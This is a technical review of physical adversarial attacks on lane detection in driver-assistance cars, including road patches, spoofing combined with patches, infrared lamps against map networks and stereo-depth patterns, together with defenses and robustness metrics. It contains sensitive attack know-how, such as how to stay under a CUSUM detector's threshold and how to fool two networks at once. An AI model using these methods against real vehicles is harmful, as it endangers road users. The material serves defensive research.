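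A safer rule for lane centering might judge a source by how much it changed just before the alarm. When two sources disagree, it is impossible to tell from the disagreement alone which is wrong. A supervised car can alert the driver and slow down while limiting its steering. Braking also helps against a patch because the patch's length is fixed. Braking to a stop from 29 m/s at 4 m/s² takes about 105 m, and the longest patch that Sato and colleagues tested covers only 36 m of that.

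### Attacking the map position and the camera together

An attacker who shifts both sources by the same amount leaves no difference between them to detect. Shen and colleagues exclude this case from their tests. They argue that nobody has demonstrated such an attack and that it would be very hard to coordinate, because FusionRipper cannot predict where its attack on the localization filter will succeed, while a patch must be placed in advance.

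This argument is weaker for a car that steers by camera. The attacker only needs to push the localization in a helpful direction, not take it over, and the spoofing and the patch need not be synchronized. Suppose a spoofer near the patch holds the localized position 0.5 m too far to the right. With an allowance of 0.6 m, CUSUM raises no alarm. The patch then pulls the car to the left. The residual shrinks to zero, then grows again, and reaches 0.6 m only when the car is 1.1 m off centre. A constant offset could nearly double the deviation that the detector tolerates.

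Such an offset should be harder to maintain against a filter that uses lidar than against one that relies mainly on satellites. Using a spoofer also adds cost and legal risk, and receivers can look for its signal. A map check therefore still makes the attack harder if it forces the attacker to use a spoofer.

### Outdated maps and roadworks

When a road crew moves a lane by a metre, the detected lane differs from the map by a metre, even though there is no attack. A system like LD3 would then stop the car at the start of the roadworks.

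The length of the mismatch would distinguish roadworks from a patch, but a car at 29 m/s crosses a 36 m patch in 1.2 seconds and has to respond before it knows whether the mismatch will continue for another kilometre. The manufacturer could mark roadworks on the map and switch the check off there, as LD3 does at intersections. Attackers could then place their patches at roadworks, where patched and dirty asphalt is also least suspicious.

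Frequent updates would reduce the problem, but surveying roads and labelling lanes by hand is expensive. Companies therefore also build maps from what their customers' cars detect. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, warn that a false map uploaded by one car can corrupt the shared map for all the others. If enough cars pass an adversarial patch, the false lane it creates could become part of the map that is meant to help detect it. A company could guard against this by comparing the new lane with the paths of manually driven cars, since their drivers would have followed the real lane.

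### Maps built while driving

Some systems build a local map from the car's cameras as it drives. Networks such as MapTR and VectorMapNet take images from six cameras around the car and output lane dividers, road edges and crossings as lines seen from above. Such a map costs less than a prebuilt one and is always current, but a patch in front of the car can influence both the map and the detected lane at once, because both depend on the cameras. Side and rear cameras may help, because they view the road from different angles.

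No published attack appears to have used a marking on the road surface against these networks, but attacks from the roadside have worked. Lou and colleagues found that the networks tend to predict symmetric roads. Even without an attack, MapTR predicted a symmetric road at about a third of 100 places where one road edge turned away and the other ran straight, and VectorMapNet did so at 60. They exploited this tendency with a flashlight or a printed patch at the roadside. In the worst cases, the false map made 44% of planned routes unreachable and sent 27% of planned paths into real road edges. The attacks also changed a real test vehicle's maps at five locations. Training the networks on more asymmetric roads reduced the effect.

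In *TwinIR*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) investigated why some of these attacks fail. When a light hides one road edge, the network can often reconstruct it from another edge that is still visible. They therefore used up to two near-infrared lamps, whose light cameras register but people barely see. Averaged over three networks, the share of unreachable routes rose from 41.7% with one light source to 53.0% with two, and the share of unsafe paths rose from 26.0% to 31.7%. The attacker needed to query the network but not to know its internal workings. Agreement between parts of one camera-built map therefore gives limited protection, because an attacker can disturb several parts at once.

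### Which cars have a lane-level map

In 2021, Sato and colleagues considered a map check more practical than fitting lidar to ordinary cars, but they saw the cost of collecting and maintaining accurate lane-line data for every road as a serious obstacle. To their knowledge, lane-centering systems on sale did not generally use HD maps, and Tesla had called the approach "non-scalable". GM's Super Cruise was an exception. It launched in 2017 with a lidar-surveyed map of the highways where it worked.

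Companies have since reduced the cost by letting cars do the mapping. Lou and colleagues report that Mobileye, XPeng, Li Auto and the map suppliers TomTom and Baidu Maps have adopted maps that cars build as they drive. This answers much of the objection about scale, but only some of these maps are useful against a patch. A shared map that other cars built before the patch appeared shows the road without it, while a map that the car built from its own last few camera frames may already contain the false lane.

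Even a car with a suitable map may use it only to plan routes or to decide where the driver can switch on lane centering. To detect a patch, the car must also know its position in the lane to within a few decimetres and compare the detected lane with the mapped one many times a second.

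## Comparing the camera with lidar, radar, other cameras and other vehicles

A map check requires the car's exact position. A second sensor on the car doesn't, because it measures the road relative to the car, as the camera does. How much it helps against an adversarial marking depends on what it measures. Printed grey specks change how much visible light the road reflects to the camera, but they may barely change how it reflects a laser, and they don't affect radar.

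### Lane lines in laser light

A lidar sends out infrared laser pulses and records the distance and intensity (strength) of each reflection. Road paint contains glass beads that send light back toward its source, so lane lines usually reflect more strongly than asphalt, as *Road Markings Segmentation from LIDAR Point Clouds using Reflectivity Information* (2022) explains. Early systems detected lane lines by keeping every point above a fixed intensity. *LiDAR-based HD Map Localization using Semantic Generalized ICP with Road Marking Detection* (2024) traces this method to an entry in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars, and notes that fixed thresholds are sensitive to the conditions and the type of sensor.

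Distance and angle also change the intensity. For a matt surface of reflectivity $\rho$ at distance $R$, which the laser hits at an angle $\alpha$ from the perpendicular,

$$I \propto \frac{\rho\cos\alpha}{R^2} = \frac{\rho h}{R^3},$$

where $h$ is the height of the lidar above a flat road, so that $\cos\alpha = h/R$. Matt paint three times as reflective as asphalt would return no more light from 20 m away than bare asphalt does from 14 m. Glass beads reduce this effect, and some lidars now output a corrected reflectivity value.

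Neural networks handle such variation much better than thresholds. *K-Lane* (Paek, Kong and Wijaya, 2021) trained one on lidar scans of South Korean roads. The network flattens each scan into an overhead image and relates distant parts to each other, which helps it find long, thin lines. Its F1 score was 0.821, against 0.264 for a threshold-based method, even though detections could be off by at most one pixel (4 cm). It did almost equally well by day (0.822) and by night (0.820), while leading camera networks lose about 20% after dark on a different dataset.

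*Pandar128 dataset for lane line detection* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025) used a lidar with twice as many beams, mostly on German highways. Its simple detection method found lines up to 40 m ahead, the limit of its search range, and up to 25 m in bad weather. With a tolerance of 20 cm, the method's F1 score averaged 0.85 over six test drives but was only 0.59 on the worst one.

The range is short because the beams meet the road at a shallow angle. If 128 beams spread evenly over 40° from a height of 2 m, neighbouring beams land about 0.3 m apart at a distance of 10 m, 4.4 m apart at 40 m and 17 m apart at 80 m. At 80 m, a 3 m dash could fall between two beams.

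### The dirty road patch under a lidar

Sato and colleagues suggest checking the camera against lidar but did not test this. Their patch would probably look very different in a lidar scan, because how bright a grey looks does not determine how well it reflects infrared light. Inks that contain carbon absorb infrared, for example, while many dye-based inks barely do. If all the printed greys reflect the laser about equally, the dirt pattern disappears from the scan.

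The reprinted lane lines might disappear too, because ordinary ink contains no glass beads. A patch 5.4 m wide covers both lines of a highway lane, so the lidar might find no lines for 24 to 36 m. A network might be able to infer the missing lines from visible ones. The network of Paek and colleagues did this when other vehicles hid four to six lines, and still scored 0.759, but they did not test it on missing paint.

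If the lidar finds the real lane, the comparison needs no map position. Suppose the lidar's sideways error is 5 cm beside the car, 10 cm at 20 m and 15 cm at 40 m, and its alignment with the camera is accurate to 0.1°. With the camera errors, speed and false bend from the map example, the alarm would come 0.4, 0.8 and 1.1 seconds before the car reaches a highway line, slightly earlier than with the map. The comparison beside the car would also catch a slow drift of 0.1 m/s, raising an alarm after about three seconds, more than four seconds before the car touches the line.

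Real errors are worse than the ones assumed in these numbers. An F1 score of 0.59 means that many points were missing or more than 20 cm off. A practical check would have to tolerate gaps and require disagreement over several scans.

One option for an attacker who knows about the lidar is to make the real lines disappear from the scan. If the car treats the missing lines as ordinary wear and falls back on the camera alone, the lidar offers no protection.

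The attacker's other option is to create false lines for the lidar. *Effect of road marking materials on LiDAR response* (2023) compares paint with standard and premium glass beads by the intensity and number of lidar points, both of which an attacker could also influence by choosing materials. A strip of dark reflective tape might look like a repair to the driver but like a lane line in the lidar scan. The false line in the scan would have to bend the same way as the false lane in the camera image, and at night the strip would shine in the car's headlights.

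Rain can weaken the camera and the lidar at the same time. *Effects of the Wet Retroreflectivity and Luminance of Pavement Markings* (2019) explains that a layer of water bends light so that ordinary markings send much of it away from the driver or camera. The study concerns cameras at night, but lidar relies on the same kind of reflection.

A car could turn its lidar scan into a camera-like image, which would avoid the need to train a special lidar network. *Cyclops* (Gao, Shu and colleagues, 2026) did this with a low-cost lidar on a small ground robot. Lane detection on the generated images was 93.3 to 96.1% accurate in all lighting conditions, whereas on real camera images it fell from 96.5% in good light to 71.2% in near darkness. An ordinary lane network could therefore process both kinds of image, and a patch would have to fool it in laser light as well as visible light. However, each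 generated image combines five scans, which take half a second to collect at a typical ten scans a second. That is slow compared with an attack that takes one second.

### Barriers, kerbs and road edges

A lidar can also measure the shape of the road from its barriers and kerbs, whose upright surfaces are much easier to detect at a distance than paint. The lidar that Beránek and colleagues used can detect a surface up to 200 m away even if it reflects only 10% of the light.

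Radar can also find metal guardrails, and ink doesn't affect it, but it measures angles less precisely. A 1° error misplaces a post 40 m ahead by 0.7 m, about the distance from a centred car to a highway line. Radar is more useful for measuring the distance to a barrier right beside the car.

The simplest check uses the gap between the lane line and the barrier. Let $\ell$ be the distance the camera measures to the right line and $b$ the distance the lidar measures to the barrier beyond it. The gap $b - \ell$ stays constant as long as the barrier runs parallel to the lane. If a false lane pulls the car half a metre to the left, $b$ grows from, say, 4.8 to 5.3 m while the camera still places the line 1.8 m away, so the measured gap widens from 3.0 to 3.5 m. Like a map check, this check can also catch a slow drift.

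A barrier can also supply the road curvature that a relative steering limit needs. Over a length $L$, a curve of curvature $\kappa$ bows away from the straight line between its ends by $L^2\kappa/8$, so a sideways error $e$ causes a curvature error of about $8e/L^2$. An error of 5 cm over 80 m of barrier gives a curvature error of 0.00006 per metre, which is accurate enough for such a limit. Over 40 m, the same 5 cm gives 0.00025 per metre, which is almost the whole allowance.

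Barriers start and stop, though, and the gap to them widens quickly at an exit. On local roads, parked cars hide the kerb and driveways interrupt it. A road-edge check therefore works best on highways.

### Other cameras

A second forward camera that runs the same lane network adds little protection. It views the pattern from almost the same position, and the attack already has to work from many positions as the car approaches. So both cameras are likely to detect the same false lane, and their agreement would make the false detection look more trustworthy.

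Running a different network on the second camera helps more, but the two networks may still make the same errors. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) searched for patterns that fool networks which estimate distance. The patterns it found for different networks were similar, with repeated blocks and many hollow shapes, and they also fooled networks not used in the search. Lane networks may or may not share weaknesses in this way, but an attacker who can obtain both networks can optimize a patch against both at once by minimizing $\mathcal{L}_1(P) + \mathcal{L}_2(P)$. Fooling both is harder than fooling one, because the same pattern has to produce nearly the same false lane in each network.

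Side and rear cameras offer more independent views. A side camera can measure the distance to the line right next to the car, where the patch reproduces the real line exactly. A rear camera shows road the car has already crossed. When a car travelling at 29 m/s drives onto the patch, the road 30 m behind it stays free of the patch for about a second. Neither camera shows the false bend ahead, so they can only detect that the car has started to leave its lane. If a side camera's error is 5 cm, an alarm threshold of about 22 cm would give one false alarm an hour. If the false bend causes 1 m/s² of sideways acceleration, the alarm would come about half a second before the car reaches the lane line on a highway.

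### Stereo depth

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side and calculates distance from how far an object shifts between the two images. If the lenses are $B$ apart and have a focal length of $f$ pixels, an object that shifts by $q$ pixels is at a distance of

$$Z = \frac{fB}{q}.$$

The software finds the shift by looking for the best match, the one with the lowest cost $C(x, q)$ at pixel $x$. A pattern that repeats every $s$ pixels has several equally good matches, which *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses as

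$$C(x, q) \approx C(x, q + ns) \quad \text{for any whole number } n.$$

With $f = 1000$ pixels and $B = 12$ cm, an object 10 m away shifts by 12 pixels. If its surface has a pattern that repeats every 4 pixels, shifts of 8 and 16 pixels match just as well, and these correspond to distances of 15 m and 7.5 m.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used this ambiguity in an attack that lets them control the error. Their patterns were simple and repeating, and were not optimized against a network. With the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they could make obstacles appear up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer. The attack also worked on a system that combines stereo images with lidar. In a real driving test, half a second of the pattern was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular self-driving program. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns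 can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test in which the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car.

*DepthVanish* had found plain repetition much less effective against learned depth networks. A repeated patch 7 m away appeared to be 7.1 m away, and only more carefully designed patterns worked. The results may differ because Bhupathiraju and colleagues exploit how the cameras sample and align pixels, so the details of the pattern matter.

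Both studies concern the distance to obstacles, not lane detection. A stereo camera could not detect a road patch by its depth, because the patch is as flat as the road. It could find kerbs and barriers for a road-edge check, and the weakness matters for that check. To exploit it, an attacker would need a second pattern on or near the barrier, as well as the road patch, but evenly spaced fence posts could cause false alarms without any attack.

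### Vehicles ahead

Other drivers usually follow the real lane, so their paths are evidence of where it goes. Some production systems, such as Toyota's Lane Tracing Assist, can already follow the vehicle ahead when lane lines are hard to see. But a system that follows traffic only when it can't find the lines would not follow it over a successful patch, because its network still outputs a lane. To defend against such patches, the system would have to compare its detected lane with other vehicles' paths all the time.

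The car can store the path of the vehicle ahead and compare its own path with the stored one when it reaches the same place, but it has to track its own motion in the meantime. At 29 m/s, the yaw rate error from the slow-drift example puts the stored path off by 6 cm for a vehicle 1.5 seconds ahead and by 63 cm for one 5 seconds ahead.

The dirty road patch attack targets this weakness. Sato and colleagues assume free-flowing traffic, in which the victim has at least 5 to 9 seconds of clear road ahead, or 145 to 261 m at 29 m/s. Even if radar can track a vehicle that far away, its estimated path is too uncertain to reveal a deviation of 0.735 m in time. The check works better in denser traffic, where the vehicle ahead also hides part of the patch from the camera. But an attacker who does not care which car leaves the road can wait for one with a clear road ahead.

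Vehicles ahead also wander within their lanes, change lanes and take exits. Schön and colleagues found that such departures are hard to detect without frequent false alarms. Several vehicles would be a better reference, since they rarely all move sideways in the same direction at once. However, if the vehicle ahead uses the same lane-centering system, the patch may have pulled it off course too.

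### Cross-checking or fusing the sensors

A car with a camera and a lidar can detect the lane separately with each sensor and compare the results, or it can feed both sensors' data into one network that outputs a single lane (early fusion). Early fusion is attractive in normal driving because the network can combine details from both sensors. But it leaves no separate lane estimates to compare, and a patch that affects only the camera may still distort the lane the network outputs.

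A simple weighted average shows the problem. The most accurate way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance. If the camera's error is 10 cm and the lidar's is 15 cm, the camera's weight is

$$w = \frac{0.15^2}{0.10^2 + 0.15^2} \approx 0.69.$$

A patch that shifts the camera's lane by 1 m then shifts the average by 69 cm. Comparing the two estimates would have raised an alarm, because their 1 m difference exceeds the threshold of about 78 cm that gives one false alarm an hour. An attacker can exploit weights chosen for normal driving, which favour the camera because it is usually more accurate.

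Sensor fusion has been tested under attack in object detection. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020) attacked the camera or lidar input of several networks. Without an attack, early fusion scored 0.361 and late fusion, which processes the sensors separately before combining them, scored 0.350. The camera alone scored 0.322 and lidar alone 0.238. Both fusion networks were also more robust than the single-sensor networks. Early fusion usually did slightly better than late fusion under attack, but the difference was nearly negligible for three of the four kinds of attack.

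This result seems to favour early fusion, but it does not show how well a cross-check works, because the late fusion network merged its two inputs into one answer instead of raising an alarm when they disagreed.

*Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) attacks camera-lidar networks through the camera alone, using patches that make them miss objects. It focuses on early fusion and describes the camera as the less important sensor in these networks, because lidar provides so much information about an object's shape. The camera may be more important for lane lines, because paint has no height and lidar registers only a few points on it at a distance. A fusion network might therefore rely mostly on the camera to detect lane lines, which would make it more vulnerable to a road patch.

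With three estimates, the car can use the median. If the camera places the lane centre 0.90 m to the left, the lidar 0.05 m to the left and the map 0.10 m to the right, the median is 0.05 m to the left, and the patch has almost no effect. This works only if the sources fail independently. With two cameras and a lidar, a patch that shifts both cameras' estimates in the same direction also shifts the median, even if the lidar is correct.

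A car with two estimates also needs a rule for what to do when they disagree. Spencer Hallyburton, who researches autonomous driving at Duke University, told Autonomous Vehicle International that stereo cameras could be a useful check on lidar, but that nobody had sufficiently validated software for deciding whether the two agree or what to do if they don't.

### What lidar now costs

In 2021, Sato and colleagues considered lidar impractical for ordinary cars because a unit typically cost $4,000 or more. This argument no longer holds because prices have since fallen sharply. According to Gasgoo's *Even Small Cars Adopt LiDAR*, the Chinese manufacturer Hesai cut the price of its ATX lidar for driver assistance to around $150 in 2025. KrASIA's *China LiDAR maker Hesai looks to prove Musk wrong* gives the price as $200.

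Recent sales figures support these prices. 刘 (2026), in *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成*, reports that Hesai earned 978 million yuan from 729,700 lidars in the third quarter of 2026. That averages about 1,340 yuan ($200) per unit. Of these, 638,100 were for driver assistance and the rest were for robots.

Lidar is also available on cheap cars. Gasgoo reports that BYD offers it on the small Seagull as part of a 12,000 yuan option (about $1,800), and that the Huajing S, which costs 120,000 to 150,000 yuan, has it as standard. The option costs about nine times as much as the average Hesai lidar, so the sensor is now a small part of the option's price. Repairs can still be expensive, because a damaged unit usually has to be replaced and the new one calibrated with the other sensors.

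Most of this growth is in China. Carmakers there fitted 3.24 million lidars as standard equipment in 2025, and more than 20% of new passenger cars had one, according to China Services Info's *Nation's lidar makers scaling up production*. ChinaEVHome's *Hesai Leads Global ADAS LiDAR Shipments as China Suppliers Take 95% Share* (2026) puts worldwide shipments for passenger cars at 3.7 million that year. TechInsights' *Automotive Lidar Market Consolidates on China* (2026) finds slower demand and fewer suppliers in mature markets. Demand there may pick up, since Hesai's *内幕消息截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) lists Cadillac and a leading European carmaker among its new customers.

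Even a car with lidar may use it only to detect obstacles. To check the lane that the camera detects, the car also needs software that finds paint in the laser reflections and a processor fast enough to run it. The best network that Paek and colleagues tested processed 11.6 scans a second. At that rate, it would process about 8 to 11 scans before a full-strength attack pushes a car onto a highway lane line. Cheap cars have less spare computing power. Gasgoo also notes that some models go on sale with lidar months before the carmaker enables all the functions that use it.

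## How the robustness of lane detection is measured

Some defenses change the lane detection network itself, for instance by retraining it on attacked images. To tell whether this makes the network more robust, researchers usually score it by how many points of each lane line it places correctly in the image. These scores can rank networks quite differently from a test in which the networks steer a car.

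### Accuracy and F1

The most common scores come from the TuSimple Lane Detection Challenge, a 2017 competition on highway images. Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, give the definitions. Both also worked on the dirty road patch. For one lane line, let $H$ be the set of image rows in which the score compares the detected line with the true one. Then

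$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \text{tp}_i$$

where $\text{tp}_i$ is 1 if the detected point in row $i$ lies within 20 pixels of the true point, and 0 otherwise.

F1 counts whole lines. A detected line is correct if its accuracy exceeds 0.85. With precision $P$, the share of detected lines that are correct, and recall $R$, the share of real lines that the network found,

$$F_1 = \frac{2}{1/P + 1/R}.$$

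Neither threshold has much to do with driving. For a camera 1.5 m above the road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sideways error $e$ at distance $d$ moves a point by $1000\,e/d$ pixels. If the lines are scored from 6 to 60 m ahead, the 20-pixel tolerance allows an error of 12 cm at the near end and 1.2 m at the far end.

Suppose an attack makes a straight lane appear to bend with a radius of 1.6 km. The detected points are off by at most 19 pixels, so the network scores 100% on both measures. A car that follows the detected lane at 29 m/s (65 mph) touches the real lane line after about 1.7 seconds.

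Accuracy and F1 can also be low when the car drives well. If the network places the left line 30 cm too far left and the right line 30 cm too far right, the middle of the lane is still correct and the car's driving is unaffected. But every point nearer than 15 m is more than 20 pixels off. Those points fill two thirds of the rows, so accuracy is 33% and F1 is zero.

The scores also weight all lines equally. Suppose the network misses the left line of the car's own lane but detects the left line of the next lane over. The software may treat that outer line as the left edge of the car's lane, which moves the path 1.8 m to the left if lanes are 3.6 m wide. Missing the outer line instead would lower the score by the same amount without moving the path.

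### Measuring where the car goes

Sato and Chen propose to measure the driving directly. Their end-to-end lateral deviation (E2E-LD) is the car's largest distance from the lane centre during a closed-loop drive:

$$\text{E2E-LD} = \max_{t \le T_E} |L_t - C_t|$$

Here $L_t$ is the car's sideways position at frame $t$, $C_t$ is that of the lane centre, and $T_E$ is the length of the test, set to 20 frames (one second). The test requires a new image for every frame, generated from the car's position after steering.

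That is too slow to repeat throughout a network's training, so they add a cheaper substitute, the per-frame simulated lateral deviation (PSLD). The car steers by the detected lane for one frame only. For the rest of the simulation it follows the true lane centre, which requires no further images:

$$\text{PSLD} = \frac{1}{T_p}\max_{1 \le t \le T_p} |\tilde{L}_t - C_t|$$

where $\tilde{L}_t$ is the simulated position and $T_p$ the number of simulated frames.

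Sato and Chen compared accuracy with E2E-LD on 100 one-second highway clips. In normal driving, the correlation between the two was between −0.57 and −0.65, depending on the network. A low deviation is good, so a negative correlation means that the two metrics agree, although Sato and Chen present it as a conflict. Accuracy is therefore a fair guide to ordinary driving. The case against it rests on the attacked drives, where the correlation was only −0.27 to 0.08, which makes accuracy nearly useless under attack.

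PSLD did much better under attack, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.97 (0.38 to 0.93 in normal driving). The attack figures probably overstate its performance, because they come from images along the simulated drive under attack. In the later frames the car was already off centre, and PSLD includes that offset.

Measuring the error in metres on the road instead of pixels does not solve the problem. The average distance between detected and true lines, seen from above, had a correlation of just 0.29 with E2E-LD under attack. Distant points dominate this average because their errors are large, though these points matter less for steering. *EPSM* (2025), a newer safety score for perception systems, also averages the sideways error over near and far points and may share this weakness. Unlike E2E-LD, it accounts for how fast a collision would be if the detected lane reaches into oncoming traffic.

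### Four families of lane network

In an earlier study, Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, compared one network from each of four families:

- SCNN is a segmentation network, which labels every pixel as lane line or not.
- UltraFast uses row-wise classification. In each image row it picks at most one point per line.
- PolyLaneNet fits curves, so its output is the coefficients of a polynomial, much as in older versions of openpilot.
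- LaneATT is anchor-based. It starts from a set of straight candidate lines and predicts how far the real line lies to the side of each.

Each network was attacked in three ways. The first was the dirty road patch, computed with full knowledge of the network. The second was the same kind of patch, computed without that knowledge by querying the network repeatedly. The third was a plain white line drawn on the road, with its position, angle and width chosen by a search program.

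The networks were first scored on 60 attacked scenes from TuSimple. Each network then steered through 20 recorded highway drives using the controller from openpilot 0.7.0, with each drive attacked once to the left and once to the right. An attack succeeded if it moved the car more than 0.735 m in the intended direction within 2.5 seconds. The table leaves out the query-based patch, which succeeded less often, in 25 to 53% of drives.

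| | LaneATT | SCNN | UltraFast | PolyLaneNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no attack | 94% | 89% | 87% | 72% |
| Accuracy, dirty road patch | 51% | 58% | 36% | 53% |
| Accuracy, drawn line | 78% | 72% | 58% | 68% |
| Attack success, dirty road patch | 78% | 78% | 75% | 48% |
| Attack success, drawn line | 90% | 58% | 83% | 30% |
| More than 0.735 m off without an attack | 20% | 30% | 25% | 5% |

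LaneATT looked the most robust by the usual scores, with the best F1 under every attack and the best accuracy under all but the fully informed patch. But on the road it was the easiest to attack, although it tied with SCNN on the dirty road patch. PolyLaneNet had the lowest accuracy without an attack, yet a car using it was the hardest to push out of its lane.

This is strong evidence that the usual scores mislead, but weaker evidence that curve fitting is safe, because PolyLaneNet is biased toward straight lines and highways are mostly straight. A network that always output a straight lane would resist every attack in this test, but a car following it would leave the road at the first real bend. The last row of the table also suggests a problem with the set-up. Sato and Chen used existing networks trained on TuSimple's images, which come from a different camera, and three of the four strayed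 too far in at least a fifth of the drives without any attack.

PolyLaneNet's measured robustness also depends on which network the attack was optimized against. White lines optimized against PolyLaneNet itself pushed the car out of its lane, to either side, in 48% of drives. Lines optimized against LaneATT did so in 90% of drives with PolyLaneNet, so the first search had failed to find the lines that work best on PolyLaneNet. The same could happen with a defended network, where a low success rate may only mean that the search missed more effective lines.

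The ranking can also change when the models are trained further. In the 2022 study, PolyLaneNet had the lowest average deviation under attack, 0.38 m, against 0.48 m for SCNN, 0.58 m for UltraFast and 0.72 m for LaneATT. Sato and Chen then trained all four further on clips from the camera used in the test. After this, PolyLaneNet deviated less without an attack (0.13 m instead of 0.20 m) but more under attack (0.54 m), slightly behind SCNN at 0.52 m.

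In *WIP*, a 2022 workshop version of the comparison, Sato and Chen point out that Tesla's Model S used segmentation and openpilot used curve fitting, the two families that held up best against drawn lines. They credit careful design by the companies, but with only one network tested per family, the match could as easily be luck.

### Attacks that make the car stop

*Highway Hijackers*, a 2024 study by Blazevic, Toch and Basic, showed that E2E-LD has a blind spot of its own. They tested four segmentation networks in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, at a target speed of 100 km/h. They generated 100 scenarios for each attack and counted only those that the car completed when there was no attack.

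The adversarial patch was either pasted into the camera image, where it stayed in the same spot in every frame, or placed in the simulated scene, so that it grew and moved in the image as the car approached. An attack counted as successful if the car left the road, or if the network found fewer than two lane lines in more than half of the last 20 simulation steps.

| Network | Pasted into image: success | Deviation | Placed in scene: success | Deviation |
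|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.7% | 0.07 m (stopped) | 98.3% | 0.00 m (stopped) |
| ERFNet | 99.0% | 0.26 m | 20.7% | 2.71 m |
| RESA | 100% | 0.40 m | 66.7% | 1.64 m |
| SCNN | 100% | 0.00 m (stopped) | 47.5% | 0.06 m (stopped) |

With ResNet-50 and SCNN, every successful attack left the model detecting no lane lines. The controller brakes when no lane is detected, so the car stopped near the lane centre. ResNet-50's deviation was 0.20 m without an attack and 0.00 m with the patch, so deviation alone makes the attack look like an improvement. A car that stops in a highway lane is in danger, so a test has to record stops separately.

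Only the second method resembles a marking on a road, and its success rates are probably too low because Blazevic and colleagues optimized the patch for a single frame. The dirty road patch was also much weaker when optimized for a single frame than when optimized over a vehicle's whole approach.

Other benchmarks have the same problem with stopped cars. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) examines Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop test for complete driving systems. Across eight systems, its passenger comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the time the car spent standing still. A corrected score based on distance driven lowered the correlation to 0.06.

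### Natural illusions

Lane networks also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, built a benchmark of such cases called LanEvil++. It covers 14 kinds of illusion in four groups:

- road damage: cracks, repairs, tyre marks and guard rails that look like lane lines
- obstruction by pedestrians, bicycles or other vehicles
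- shadows of streetlights, fences, railings and wires
- reflections of sunlight, of streetlights and from other vehicles

One dataset recreates illusions in 94 scenes in the simulator CARLA, at five levels of severity. Of its 90,292 images, 40,000 are clean images for training. The other 50,292 are for testing and include each scene with and without its illusion.

Across seven lane networks, the illusions lowered accuracy by an average of 5.27 percentage points and F1 by 10.49. Shadows reduced accuracy most, by 7.20 points, and road damage least, by 2.59. Reflections reduced F1 slightly more than shadows did (13.4 points against 12.8). The accuracy loss ranged from 2.51 points for the mildest illusions to 19.07 for the most severe.

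A model that loses less accuracy to the illusions can still be less accurate than one that loses more. SCNN lost the least, 4.05 points, and GANet the most, 7.53, but GANet still reached 80.55% with the illusions present, while SCNN reached only 69.36% without them.

Zhang and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests on eight of the scenes, two from each group, with five runs each. They counted a failure when the car moved more than 0.285 m sideways within 2.5 seconds. With road damage, openpilot exceeded this limit in 92.31% of frames, and in the scene with tyre marks it hit a wall. The group that reduced accuracy least therefore still caused severe driving failures, though openpilot's network was not among the seven networks. LMDrive, a driving system built on a language model, failed in 77.5% of cases with illusions and 11.25% without.

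On a tabletop track, a small robot car steered by LaneATT completed 32 of 40 runs under normal conditions and 9 of 40 with artificial shadows or road damage. The car moved at 0.2 m/s and could only turn left, turn right or go straight, so these results are weak evidence of how a real car would perform.

Zhang and colleagues propose MIDA, a training method to make networks more robust. For lane networks, it selects the images on which the network scores below average and maps which parts of each image most influence the output. It then cuts out influential regions that contain no lane line, along with some that the network ignored, and blends them into other training images to train the network not to mistake them for lane lines. MIDA raised accuracy by an average of 4.23% on LaneATT and UltraFast, while other methods, including adversarial training, averaged gains of 1.24%. These accuracy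 gains do not establish that a car would drift less.

Unlike an adaptive attacker's pattern, a shadow is not designed to fool a particular network and does not change when the manufacturer adds a defense. A network that handles all 14 illusions in LanEvil++ could still fail against an optimized pattern, so good results on LanEvil++ are no evidence of security.

The benchmark is more useful for measuring false alarms. A detector of dirty patches or false lines might mistake repairs, tyre marks and stripes of shadow for an attack, and drivers meet these every day. If a car passes 20 such places an hour and the detector flags 5% of them, the driver gets one alarm an hour. But a warning is useful when a shadow has bent the detected lane, so a test should count alarms separately for scenes where the detected lane was right and scenes where it was wrong.

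### When a component fails and the car does not

A network's errors matter only if they affect the car's steering. *SoK* (2022), a survey of research on attacks and defenses for autonomous driving, separates tests of a single component from closed-loop tests of the whole system, including steering. Of 63 works, 90.5% tested a component and only 25.4% the whole system.

Results for a detector alone can differ greatly from results for the complete driving system. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested well-known object-hiding attacks against a complete driving system, and none caused a collision or a traffic violation. Nguyen and colleagues note that such attacks can make the detector miss more than 70% of the time and still have no effect on the vehicle. One reason may be that the software needs only one detection to keep track of an obstacle.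 If a detector misses the obstacle in 70% of frames, and the misses are independent, it misses all ten frames in half a second only roughly 3% of the time.

Lane errors can cancel out. If the detected lane jumps left in one frame and right in the next, the car hardly moves sideways, even if accuracy is low. But a slight bend in the detected lane that persists for a second and a half can take the car out of its lane without lowering the accuracy score.

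The weaker attacks may not stay harmless. Those in the same 2023 study became much more effective when they were redesigned around the whole driving system. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found a lack of research into why some attacks on a network never affect the vehicle. Without that knowledge, it is hard to tell whether an attack failed because of a real safeguard or because it was poorly targeted.

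A closed-loop test can also lead researchers to credit a hardened network when the controller kept the car in its lane. According to *Comfortably Stuck*, the default controller in Bench2Drive can replace a network's own steering with an angle toward the next point on the route. Wong and colleagues found that a rule of this kind kept attacked cars in their lanes.

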